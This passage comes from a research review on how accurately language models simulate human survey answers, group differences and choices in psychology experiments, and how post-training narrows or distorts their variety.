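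Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, demonstrated the difference with a biased coin. They told a model the probability of heads and asked it to simulate one flip. The probabilities it assigned to "H" and "T" were far from those given in the prompt. The error did not appear when the model wrote out 30 flips or stated the percentages.

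They found the same pattern in surveys of political opinions, values in different countries and interest in books. The table gives the average total variation distance between the models' distributions of answers and those of real groups, so lower is better.

| Method | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probabilities | 0.550 | 0.495 |
| 30 answers in one reply | 0.278 | 0.328 |
| Stated percentages | 0.229 | 0.244 |

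Giving every option an equal share would have produced a distance of 0.363, so both models' answer probabilities were worse than a guess that used no information about people. Much of GPT-4's error was overconfidence, since adjusting the temperature reduced its distance to 0.273. The same adjustment hardly reduced Llama's distance (0.469).

Newer models show a similar gap. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested four models on the World Values Survey and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for completely different ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.274 when it gave single answers and 0.037 when it stated percentages. The gap depends on training. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), most general-purpose models also did better when stating a distribution, but models fine-tuned on data from behavioural experiments tended to do better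 when sampled. One of these, Centaur-70B, ranked second when sampled and last when stating percentages.

Answer probabilities also depend on how the researcher labels the options. For *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2024), Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner put 25 questions from the American Community Survey to 43 models, both base and post-trained. All of the models had a substantial bias involving the label "A", and small models were especially likely to choose it. When the researchers averaged over different orders of the options, the answers became close to evenly split, whatever the question. The split in people's answers varies much more from question to question. Americans divide almost equally on the question about their sex, for example, but most say no when asked whether they gave birth in the past year.

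These models' answers varied too much, and researchers could learn nothing about people from the variation. A model that splits its answers evenly among the options will most closely match whichever group is most divided, so it can appear to share that group's opinions without having learned anything about them.

### How accurate stated percentages are

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) puts 20 datasets of human responses into one format and tests 45 models on them. The data come from more than 130 countries and cover opinions, personality, moral dilemmas, risky choices, ratings of jokes and factual questions. For each question, a model predicts the share of people who chose each option. The team asked post-trained models to state these shares as percentages, and for base models used the probabilities they assigned to each answer.

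The score compares a model's error with that of a guess that gives every option an equal share:

score = 100 × (1 − the model's distance from people ÷ the equal guess's distance from people)

If people split 70/20/10, the equal guess has a total variation distance of 0.37. A model that predicts 60/25/15 has a distance of 0.10 and scores about 73. In practice, the benchmark divides by the equal guess's average distance over a whole dataset, because the equal guess's distance is zero on a question where people split evenly.

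The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80, which means its error was about two-fifths lower than the equal guess's. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. Larger models did better, but reasoning before answering made little difference. Claude's score fell slightly to 39.46 when it reasoned first, and o4-mini's rose from 27.77 to 28.99 when it reasoned more.

The averages combine very different results across tasks. Claude scored 67 on American opinion questions, but below zero on ratings of jokes and on a questionnaire about Machiavellianism, the tendency to manipulate others. Hu and colleagues suggest that training a model to behave well makes it worse at simulating people whose traits conflict with that training. If so, the model would lose accuracy at the tail of human behaviour, but the benchmark doesn't isolate the cause.

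The same team compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions. On questions where people largely agreed, post-training raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank steadily as people disagreed more, and disappeared at a normalised entropy of about 0.8. (Normalised entropy is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if the options are equally popular.) For a yes-or-no question, 0.8 corresponds to a split of roughly 75 to 25. The base models did better on questions that divided people more evenly than that.

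Hu and colleagues attribute this to training objectives, since reward-based training, unlike pretraining, favours concentrating on one good answer. The results fit that explanation, but a simpler one could account for part of them. A base model whose answers are always nearly even will score well on questions that divide people evenly, even if it cannot predict how people divide on any question. The different answer formats are a less likely cause, since stating percentages usually helps post-trained models. Overall, post-training helped more than it hurt. In a statistical breakdown, the team attributes a gain of 6.5 points to its direct effect, probably because models followed the instructions better, and a loss of 1.7 points to narrower answers.

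Bang and colleagues express a model's accuracy as a number of respondents, because a polling company can't work out from a score out of 100 how many interviews the model could save. A random sample of people also misses the true share for each answer by some amount, and its expected squared error is inversely proportional to its size. If a model's average squared error equals that of a sample of 20 people, the model is worth 20 respondents.

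Sixteen models, including GPT-6-astra and Claude-Fable-5.2, predicted human answers to 961 questions from older surveys as accurately as samples of 6 to 23 respondents would, depending on the model. If people split 60/40 on a question, a sample of 23 would typically miss by about 10 percentage points. Guessing that people would choose every option equally often was as accurate as a sample of 4. Using the average human answer to other questions with the same options was as accurate as a sample of 8, which was better than some of the smaller models.

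Models may have seen the older results in training. Claude-Fable-5.2 was worth 345 respondents on 21 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American adults, but between 13 and 79 on each of the other six survey programmes. The team therefore added 250 questions from polls conducted in October and November 2026, after all the models had been trained. On these questions, the models were worth between 7 and 49 respondents. The higher figures are probably due to most of the new polls coming from the United States and Western Europe, where all the models were more accurate.

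Asking several models was hardly better than asking one. On the older surveys, the sixteen models together were worth 25 respondents, but would have been worth 207 if their errors had been unrelated. When the best model missed by more than five percentage points, the second-best missed in the same direction 93% of the time. Models from different companies therefore overlap in their mistakes about public opinion, as they did in creative tasks.

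Adding real survey results to the prompt helped much more. On weekly American polls, Claude-Fable-5.2 was as informative as 31 respondents without them, and as about 50 when the prompt included the results for half of the survey's other questions.

Most of these figures measure how well a model can describe a population. A model that does this as well as a sample of 49 respondents does not necessarily produce 49 answers that vary as people's do.

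### Preferences without the spread

*Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models by having them answer as individual customers. It used an experiment from 2010 in which 52 Koreans in their twenties chose between three brands of instant noodles. Each person saw 12 promotions, with four kinds of offer for each brand. Nobody had published the data, so the models are unlikely to have learned the results in training.

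The models matched people most closely when choosing brands. The share of simulated respondents picking each brand under each promotion correlated with the human share at up to 0.957. The prompt made this easier by listing each respondent's usual preferences, such as 50% for one brand, 30% for another and 20% for the third.

The models did much worse on the number of packs each person would buy. The researchers measured this with the Wasserstein distance, which here is the average number of packs by which the predicted answers would have to shift to match the distribution of human answers. The most accurate model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a distance of 1.47 packs. Using the pooled human answers from all promotions as the prediction for each one gave a distance of only 0.64. Predicting that everyone would buy exactly the average number for that promotion gave 2.67, and two of the models did worse.

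A researcher who checked only averages could easily miss how far a model's answers are from the full distribution. Qwen3-VL-8B, the model with the most accurate averages, was off by 0.73 packs on average purchases but by 1.81 packs on the full distribution.

The promotions changed people's purchases only slightly, which made the pooled human answers difficult to beat. The sample was also small, and a wider range of ages might give different results. Asking the models to reason first made the fit worse for all three kinds of answer, and asking for structured reasoning made it worse still, so a lack of deliberation does not explain their narrow answers. Moon and colleagues suggest that reasoning commits a model to a justification, which leaves fewer plausible answers.

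### Flattened groups and exaggerated stereotypes

Models tend to simulate particular groups less well than whole populations, even though describing a respondent is a form of conditioning and should help if a model can simulate many kinds of people. On questions chosen because groups answer them differently, SimBench scores fell by 1 to 5 points, depending on the model, when the prompt specified a group. The drop was largest for groups defined by how religious they were (9.9 points) and smallest for those defined by gender (1.2 points).

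In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared the free-text answers of people and models. They recruited 3,200 Americans across 16 identities, based on race, gender, age and disability, and asked four models from 2023 to answer from the perspective of each identity. Some questions were about the identity itself, such as what it is like to be a woman in American society, and others were about political issues, such as immigration.

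Within a group, the models' answers varied less than people's on nearly every measure. A set of 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three of the five categories used to sort them. Asked to speak as a non-binary person, models often described the difficulty of having their pronouns ignored. One human participant instead explained that they used both "he" and "they", which the models' accounts left out. Raising the temperature didn't solve the problem. At 1.4, GPT-4 wrote nonsense, and its answers still varied less in meaning than people's.

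Wang and colleagues also asked people outside each group to imagine how a member would answer. For several identities, the models' answers were closer to these imitations than to what members themselves wrote. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 focused on being unable to see crowds at the border. The researchers argue that this happens because text rarely records its author's identity, so phrases like "a blind person" often come from outsiders. Replacing the label "Black man" or "Black woman" with a distinctive name often moved the answers closer to those of group members, which supports this explanation.

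Their explanation for the lack of variety is less convincing. They argue that the logarithmic penalty rewards likely answers and therefore erases differences within a group. But as the earlier example of tea, coffee and water showed, a model minimises that penalty by giving each answer its true share. All four models also had further training after pretraining, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of that training from those of pretraining.

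Chen and colleagues found that differences between groups explain too much of the variation in models' answers, an error that looks like the opposite of flattening. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the models' answers. For attitudes to gender roles, the figures were about 10% for people and 60% to 69% for the models. These are extreme cases, and for a typical question the models' share was 3 to 14 percentage points too high, excluding one set of results in which most replies were invalid.

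Flattening means too little variety within a group, and caricature means too large a difference between groups. They are easy to confuse because both raise the share of variation that group membership explains. For example, if two equally large groups answer on a five-point scale, with averages of 2.8 and 3.2 and a variance of 1 within each group, group membership explains about 4% of the variation.

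| Simulation | Group averages | Variance within each group | Variation explained by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 2.8 and 3.2 | 1.0 | 4% |
| Flattened | 2.8 and 3.2 | 0.1 | 29% |
| Caricatured | 2.0 and 4.0 | 1.0 | 50% |

The flattened simulation has the right averages but makes group membership look seven times as important as it is. Flattening can even turn a small difference between groups into a total one. If 55% of one group and 45% of another support a policy, a model that always gives each group's most common answer will show 100% support in the first and none in the second. Chen and colleagues found that models inflated the differences between groups by a factor of two to four. Always giving the most common answer cannot fully explain their results, because the exaggeration also appeared when models stated percentages.

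Caricature can make a simulated population too varied overall. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) had three models predict how 340 GSS respondents would rate the safety of vaccines. GPT-5.4-mini's predictions had 26% of the variance of the real answers, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's had 164%. Claude predicted that 34% of respondents would disagree that vaccines are safe, but only 4% did, and its errors were largest for Republicans. GPT-5.4-mini predicted that nobody would disagree. Both models largely missed the neutral answer, which a quarter of respondents chose.

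A conventional statistical model that used the same six facts about each respondent also produced too little variance, but its 71% of the real variance was well above GPT-5.4-mini's 26%. The researchers used GPT-5.4-mini's most common answer for each respondent over ten runs, but this did not cause the low variance, because single runs gave 27%.

The two errors need different remedies. Drawing more varied answers could help with flattening, but it would not correct a group's average. Adding real data to the prompt can do that. Bang and colleagues found that Claude-Fable-5.2's predictions for a subgroup were as informative as answers from 27 of its members. When they added the real result for the whole population to the prompt, the number rose to 163. The model had been making similar errors about the subgroup and the population, so the population result largely corrected its subgroup predictions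 too.

### Why a model can vary too little or too much

These results don't show whether low variety is a permanent feature of language models, because a model may not have learned the distribution that researchers compare it with. Skobelev and colleagues tested this possibility with theory and experiments. They used the collision ratio R, which is above 1 when a model's answers match each other more often than people's do.

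Imagine fine-tuning many copies of a model, each on a different random sample of human answers. The copies will end up with slightly different probabilities. Skobelev and colleagues show that their average collision ratio is

R = 1 + (variance + squared bias + alignment) ÷ C

where C is the collision probability for people. The three terms in brackets work as follows:

- Variance measures how much the probabilities differ between copies. It can only raise R, because squaring gives extra weight to large values. If one copy gives an answer 80% and another gives it 60%, the average of their squares is 0.50, compared with 0.49 if both give it 70%.
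- Bias is the difference between the copies' average probability for an answer and the true share. Squaring the bias for each answer and adding up the results also gives a number that can only raise R.
- Alignment is twice the sum of each answer's true share multiplied by its bias. It is positive if the copies overestimate common answers and negative if they underestimate them.

The table applies the formula to people who split 70/20/10, so that C is 0.54. The variance of 0.02 is an invented figure.

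| Copies' average shares | Variance | Squared bias | Alignment | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80/15/5 | 0.02 | 0.015 | +0.11 | 1.27 |
| 70/20/10 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 1.04 |
| 60/25/15 | 0.02 | 0.015 | −0.11 | 0.86 |

Learning from a limited sample doesn't always cause mode collapse. Even if a model's estimates of how often people give each answer are right on average, its answers will repeat slightly more than people's do. But if it underestimates how often people give common answers, its answers can vary more than theirs.

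To measure each term directly, the team created two artificial languages with known probabilities and trained 10,000 small models on each. For one language, the models started with random weights. The models trained on the least data varied too much, while most of those trained on more data varied too little. For the other language, the models started out giving a few common tokens high probability. This sometimes increased repetition, but variance and squared bias accounted for most of the excess.

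### A limit on how far variety can be wrong

The second part of the theory links variety to the penalty that pretraining and SFT minimise. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from people to a model is the amount by which the model's average penalty exceeds the lowest possible value. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the difference between the two collision probabilities can never be larger than the square root of this divergence:

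|C(people) − C(model)| ≤ √KL

In the earlier example of drinks, the model with shares of 90%, 5% and 5% had a penalty of 0.97, against a minimum of 0.80. The KL divergence is therefore 0.17, and its square root, 0.41, is the limit on the difference between the collision probabilities. Those probabilities are 0.54 and 0.815, so they differ by 0.275, which is within the limit. If further training reduced the divergence to 0.01, the difference could be at most 0.1.

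A collision depends on a pair of answers, so the two collision probabilities can't differ by more than the total variation distance between pairs from the model and pairs from people. By Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence for pairs. Two independent answers have twice the divergence of one, so the collision probabilities differ by at most the square root of the KL divergence for a single answer.

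The result applies to any similarity score between 0 and 1, as well as to exact matches. But it is of little use for long texts, because the divergence adds up over every token. If each token adds 0.01 on average, the total reaches 1 after 100 tokens, and the limit then allows a difference of any size.

### Fine-tuning on human answers and human code

Skobelev and colleagues then fine-tuned four small post-trained models, of two to four billion parameters, on the GSS, the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies. Each prompt described a respondent by traits such as age, sex, education and region or country, then asked for one answer option. The team compared the models' answer probabilities with how often two real members of the same group agreed. They included a group only on questions that at least 60 of its members had answered, which left about 8,000 to 18,000 combinations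 of question and group per survey.

The same four models also learned from CodeNet, a collection of people's solutions to programming problems. For each problem, the researchers compared the structure of a model's programs with that of solutions a contest judge had accepted, instead of counting exact matches. They turned each program into a tree that ignores names and formatting, and rated two programs as more similar if it took fewer changes to turn one tree into the other.

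The table gives median collision ratios before and after fine-tuning on all the available data. For surveys, it shows the range across the three.

| Model | Surveys, before | Surveys, after | Code, before | Code, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.05–2.42 | 0.99–1.00 | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28–2.92 | 1.01 | 1.64 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.61–2.02 | 1.00–1.01 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.99–1.10 | 0.99–1.02 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

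Three of the four models began with far too little variety on surveys. On code, some models began with less variety than humans and others with more, and Qwen3.5 4B was too repetitive on one task and too varied on the other. More human data brought every model close to the human level of variety.

Fine-tuning on a small amount of data could move a model further from the human level. Qwen3.5 2B began near 1 on the GSS but rose to 2.22 early in fine-tuning before falling back toward 1. Beyond about 3,000 examples, each being one person's answer to one question, all the survey medians stayed within 10% of the human level.

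The code results warrant more caution because a program counted if it was valid Python, even if it did not solve the problem. Some of the Qwen models' extra variety may therefore have come from wrong solutions. Only 13.5% of Qwen3.5 4B's programs were valid before fine-tuning, compared with 89.7% afterwards.

These results refute the idea that low variety is inherent in language models. Networks that gave narrow answers could match people's variety after more training on the same logarithmic penalty, which also counts against the argument that this penalty must reduce variety within groups. A model that was simply an average of its text should not have been able to match people's variety, and should not have begun with too much variety on code.

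Preference training, by contrast, does not aim to match how often people give each answer. Skobelev and colleagues note that in that case part of the difference in variety can remain no matter how much data there is.

The survey test was also easier than many real uses. It held back some respondents but not whole questions, so it shows that the models could learn how groups answer questions in their training data. A company with a new question would need a model that could predict how groups answer it without training on any answers to it. The team cites an experiment by Xie and colleagues in which fine-tuning one model on 1,000 records made its answers to other surveys more realistic, which suggests that some of the benefit carries over.

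A model can have a ratio of 1 and still answer differently from people. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3.5 2B had ratios close to 1, but its median total variation distance from people was at least 0.32 on every survey. Fine-tuning reduced the median distances for all four models to between 0.06 and 0.11.

Rare answers are the hardest to check in this way because they barely affect collisions. If people split 70/20/9/1 and a model splits 70/20/10/0, the collision ratio is 1.003 even though the model never gives the fourth answer. The KL divergence would reveal the omission by becoming infinite, but researchers can estimate it only for answers that appear in their human sample. A survey prompt at least lists every option, whereas a model writing a story or brainstorming has to come up with the rare answer itself.

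## Simulated participants in psychology experiments

Unlike surveys, which record what people say they think, psychology experiments record what people do, including their mistakes. Many experimental tasks have a correct or most profitable answer, so when a model predicts people's choices wrongly, researchers can check whether its predictions lean towards that answer. The data often cover a person's whole session, so researchers can also test how well a model predicts that individual.

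### Scoring a model on people's actual choices

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) introduced Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of experiments with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses. Each transcript gives the instructions, everything one participant saw and every choice they made. In one experiment, people judged whether compound words were real or invented. The participant in the paper's example correctly rejects "bunkpunk" and accepts "bloodshed", but wrongly rejects "seaplane".

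To score a model, the team takes the probability the model gave to each key the person pressed, given everything earlier in the transcript, and averages the same logarithmic penalty as in pretraining. A lower score is better. Suppose one model gives the correct key a probability of 90% for both "bloodshed" and "seaplane". The participant got "bloodshed" right and "seaplane" wrong, so the model's penalties are 0.11 and 2.30, an average of 1.20. A model that gives the correct key only 70% has penalties of 0.36 and 1.20, an average of 0.78. The second model gives the correct keys lower probabilities, but it predicts this person better because it gave the mistake a probability of 30% instead of 10%.

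### Base models predict people slightly better

The team tested open models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. In almost every direct comparison, the base model predicted people better than its post-trained version did. The team measured the gap with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The average d was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to process images.

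All three effects are smaller than a d of 0.2, which psychologists conventionally call small. If the scores followed bell curves, a d of 0.14 would mean that a random score from the post-trained model was worse than a random score from the base model about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The result is notable because it is consistent across model families, sizes and kinds of training.

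The gap has grown in one family, Qwen. The average d for its instruction-tuned models was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. This means that post-training lost more of what the base model had learned. Newer assistants do not necessarily predict people worse than older ones, however, because Qwen's base models also became better at predicting people over these generations.

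The prompt format does not explain the gap. Post-trained models did even worse in the chat format they were trained on than in the plain text used for the main results. The gap appeared in every type of experiment and was largest in reasoning and in psycholinguistics, which studies how people process language. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models learn the shortcuts and biases in human reasoning, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them.

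### Less randomness is not the whole explanation

Post-training might simply make a model's predictions less random. The model would still give the highest probability to the same option as before, but too little to the others. The team tested this by measuring accuracy, the share of choices in which the person chose the model's most probable option.

For example, suppose 60% of people prefer a guaranteed $45 to a 50% chance of $100, although the gamble pays $50 on average. The table compares three imaginary models.

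| Model | Probability of choosing the certain $45 | Average penalty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches people | 60% | 0.67 | 60% |
| Same favourite, less random | 90% | 0.98 | 60% |
| Different favourite | 40% | 0.75 | 40% |

Both errors raise the penalty, but accuracy falls only when the model's most likely answer differs from people's. Reducing randomness alone, as lowering the temperature does, leaves accuracy unchanged. Post-trained models were less accurate than their base models on the experiments with a fixed set of options, so their most likely answers had moved away from people's. Post-training therefore shifted the location of the answer distribution, in addition to any change in its spread.

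The test does not show how much each change contributes to the higher penalty. The favoured answer can also change after a tiny shift, such as from 51% to 49%, so lower accuracy alone does not show that the answers moved far.

### Predictions that are too rational

Choices between gambles help show how models' answers differ from people's, because there is a standard benchmark for them. A simple rule of rational choice is to take the gamble with the higher expected value, which is the average amount it would pay over many plays. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared models' predictions with people's choices in 9,831 problems of this kind. People's choices correlated with the rule at 0.48. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what a person would choose, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rule and only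 0.61 with people's real choices.

Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.28 with the rule and also matched people's choices less well, so the rational slant came with the reasoning. The correlation was also higher in more capable models, rising from 0.57 in the smallest Llama 3 model to 0.80 in a larger one. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead of people's, its predictions became less rational and closer to people's actual choices.

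People make a similar mistake when they infer what someone wants from that person's choices, because they tend to assume the person is rational. GPT-4o's inferences in such a task correlated with people's at 0.97. A model could therefore have learned from its training text how people expect others to behave, rather than how they do behave. All five models in the study had gone through post-training, so the results cannot separate this explanation from an effect of post-training.

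Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models by how well each model's predictions correlated with people's decisions. In games with several rounds, such as bargaining over a sum of money, the base model did better in 213 of 235 comparisons. But in games with only one round, the post-trained model did better in 57 of 71 pairs, and in choices between lotteries it did better in 62 of 90.

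Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training shifts predictions towards how people ought to act. This makes predictions more accurate where people follow the theory, and less accurate where they bluff, retaliate or return favours. In the one-round games, the correlation with the theoretical solution was 0.28 for the base models, 0.41 for the post-trained models and 0.62 for people's choices, so post-training moved predictions towards the theory without making them more rational than people.

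Their round-by-round results could also mean that base models are simply better at continuing a pattern. In the first round of bargaining, the post-trained models won 61 comparisons to 32, but from the second round on, when the prompt includes what the person has already done, the base models won 82 to 4. The Psych-201 transcripts also include each person's earlier choices, so the same ability could explain part of the gap there.

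### Answers drawn towards an ideal

In *Exploring Value Biases*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model's answers lean towards what is desirable rather than what is common. They asked GPT-4 for the average amount of something, the ideal amount, and the first number that came to mind. For daily hours of television, at a temperature of zero, it gave 3.5 as the average, 2 as the ideal and 2.5 as the first number. At a higher temperature, the first number was on the ideal side of the average for 24 of 36 topics.

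That result is weaker evidence than it looks. In 32 of the 36 topics, the spontaneous numbers averaged between 2 and 6, including 3.7 for the calories a person eats in a day. Because the ideal was usually below the average, and often zero, a model that answered 3.3 to every question would have fallen on the ideal side of the average in 26 topics.

A second experiment mostly avoids this problem. The researchers invented a hobby called glubbing and gave GPT-4 the weekly hours of 100 people, which averaged about 45. Some prompts described glubbing as healthy and gave higher grades for more hours, while others did the reverse. GPT-4 reported the average accurately in both cases, but the number it gave spontaneously moved towards the hours with better grades. Earlier experiments found a similar tendency in people, so a model's pull towards the ideal is a distortion only when it is stronger than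 people's or towards a different ideal.

Digital twins, which are models given detailed information about one real person and asked to answer as that person would, allow a more direct comparison with people. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, gave twins built from several models a set of classic tests of biased reasoning. Depending on the model, the twins reproduced between 5 and 11 of the 16 effects found in the human sample. In one task, where the best strategy is to predict the more frequent outcome every time, all the models chose that strategy but only 30% of people did. In a scenario about vaccination, about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine because they would rather risk harm by doing nothing than by acting. Among the five models with reported figures, between 0.2% and 9.4% of twins refused, so these models rarely gave an answer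 that is common among people.

A model can also show a human bias because its training data describes the experiment. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used digital twins, which are language models that simulate specific people, to test the default effect, the tendency to stay with a preselected option. The twins showed a strong effect in a classic version of the experiment but not in a new one. They also answered factual questions almost perfectly, although the people they represented did not.

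In economic games, simulated participants' choices do not fit neatly with either rational or ideal answers. In the latest version of *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used Claude Opus 5.5 to simulate 1,052 American adults. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each player earns more by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does, 64% of the real participants cooperated. Simulations that used only demographic facts cooperated 98% of the time, which is kinder but less profitable. But in a game with a shared fund, the same simulations contributed 56% of their money, while people contributed 74%. Without any personal information, Claude always cooperated in the first game and gave half its money in the second. These look more like stock answers than the result of a consistent aim.

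*Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024) found that most of the models tested reasoned less deeply than people in a two-player game. Each player asks for between 11 and 20 shekels and receives that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. Asking for 19 makes sense if the other player asks for 20, 18 if the other asks for 19, and so on. People typically asked for 17, which takes three steps of reasoning. Seven of the eight models, all from 2024 or earlier, tended to ask for 20 or 19. The exception, GPT-3.5, gave more varied answers than people did.

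### Describing the participant

Binz and colleagues also tested whether describing the participant improves a model's predictions. They put a short interview before each transcript, giving the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnosis and questionnaire results, where available. The effect on the score ranged from a d of −0.02 to 0.02, for both base and instruction-tuned models. The pattern was the same when they included only experiments on development, where age is known to affect behaviour.

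This is a demanding test, because a person's age may add little information when a model has dozens of that person's choices. It shows that a description adds almost nothing to a record of behaviour in the same task, but a description could still be useful without such a record.

Peng and colleagues ran 19 new studies with 1,784 people who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences. They gave each person's earlier answers to GPT-4.1 to create a simulated "twin", then compared the twin with the person on 164 outcomes. They calculated accuracy by dividing the average error by the scale's range and subtracting the result from one, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.83. They also measured the correlation between twins' and people's scores, which shows whether people who scored higher than others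 had twins that did too.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Random answers had an accuracy of 0.629, so most of the improvement over guessing came from knowing about people in general. The full record helped more with ranking people, but the correlation was only about 0.20, which accounts for 4% of the variation between them. The highest correlation with other models and settings was 0.232.

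Much of the difficulty is that people are hard to predict. The researchers also trained a conventional statistical model on the same personal information, together with other participants' answers to each new question. Even with 650 participants' answers, its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins were given no answers to the new questions, but their correlation was about the same as that of a statistical model trained on 180 participants.

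### Why good guesses vary less than people

The twins' answers had a lower standard deviation than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and the difference was statistically significant on 140. Simulated surveys also show low spread, but here there is an additional cause. A forecaster who knows little about each person makes the smallest errors by staying close to the average. If the guesses correlate at 0.20 with people's answers, squared error is lowest when the standard deviation of the guesses is one-fifth that of the answers.

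Predicting individuals accurately and simulating a realistic population are different goals unless the model knows each person very well. For example, Park and colleagues fine-tuned an open model on people's answers. It predicted choices in economic games with smaller errors than any of their prompted simulations, but it did so by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

Simulated answers can also match the overall distribution without matching individual participants. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, point out that shuffling realistic answers among the participants would leave the distribution unchanged, but the shuffled answers would reveal nothing about any one of them. In their tests, digital twins could reproduce average effects while providing little information about which people differed from the average.

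Forecasting does not explain all of the missing variety. Park and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the General Social Survey 200 times with no information about a respondent. On 83% of the questions, all 200 runs gave the same answer. On average, 98% of the runs gave the model's most common answer to a question, whereas about 59% of people give the most common human answer. A model simulating many people should have given answers about as varied as theirs.

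### Twins built from interviews

The same study is the most favourable evidence for digital twins. An AI interviewer asked each participant about their life and opinions for about two hours. The participants then completed surveys, personality tests, economic games and five experiments, and did so again two weeks later. The table shows how often each method predicted a participant's answer to 150 questions from the General Social Survey. The researchers removed the tested questions from the survey information to make the test fair.

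| Prediction based on | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The most common answer | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The participant's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions based on demographic facts were hardly more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. Using the interview and surveys together closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of those predictions and people's consistency with their own answers. It also raised the spread of the simulated answers from 70% to 87% of the spread in people's answers. A conventional statistical model that used survey and demographic data reached 85%, so the remaining shortfall is about what one would expect from any careful forecaster.

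These results look far better than those of Peng and colleagues, partly because the questions were closer to the information the model had. The interviews contained explicit answers to about one question in ten and a basis for inferring answers to about four in ten more. On the economic games, where people's accounts of themselves were less relevant, the extra information did not reduce the error or change how much more often the simulations made profitable choices than people did. The simulations also exaggerated the effects in the five experiments, by a median factor of 4.9 with interviews and surveys and 8.2 with demographics alone. With interviews and surveys, more than a third of the exaggeration arose because simulated people in the same condition varied too little.

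The newer Claude Opus 5.5 was about four percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o on the survey, but when it used only demographics, its answers had 70% of the spread of people's answers, compared with 94% for GPT-4o. The researchers prompted the two models differently, which may explain some of the difference. Three of the study's authors co-founded Simile, which sells simulations of human behaviour, after designing the study and collecting the data.

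### Training a model to predict people

Post-training can also make a model more like people. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) presented a model made by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, the smaller predecessor of Psych-201. When the team later tested Centaur on tasks outside its training data, it predicted people better than before fine-tuning, with an average d of 0.28 (standard error 0.10). The true average could plausibly be from about 0.1 to 0.5, but the estimated gain is about twice as large as the average loss from training models to reason.

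Centaur has not done well in every test. Gao and colleagues found that it did not reproduce people's choices in the shekel game, and the digital twins that Peng and colleagues built from it performed worse than those built from GPT-4.1. The second comparison does not isolate the effect of the fine-tuning, because GPT-4.1 is a different and newer model than the Llama model underlying Centaur.

Researchers also disagree about what successful predictions would mean. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), Centaur's developers consider it a candidate for a unified theory of cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur does not specify any mechanisms of thought and would probably fit any data with statistical regularities, including data that did not come from people. This is a strong objection to Centaur as an explanation of the mind, but it does not affect the comparison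 of models' predictions with people's behaviour. Further training on people's actual choices improved Centaur's predictions, while other post-trained models' predictions got worse, which suggests that the loss depends on what developers train models to do.

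## Where in training the variety is lost

In the Psych-201 experiments, base models predicted people slightly better than their post-trained versions. Comparing a model before and after post-training as a whole cannot show which step made the difference. Two studies looked at the steps separately and reached different conclusions. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) attributes the pattern of losses mainly to the post-training data. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) argues that base models already favour the answers that assistants repeat, and that post-training only reveals and strengthens these preferences.

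### Losses at each stage of Olmo 3

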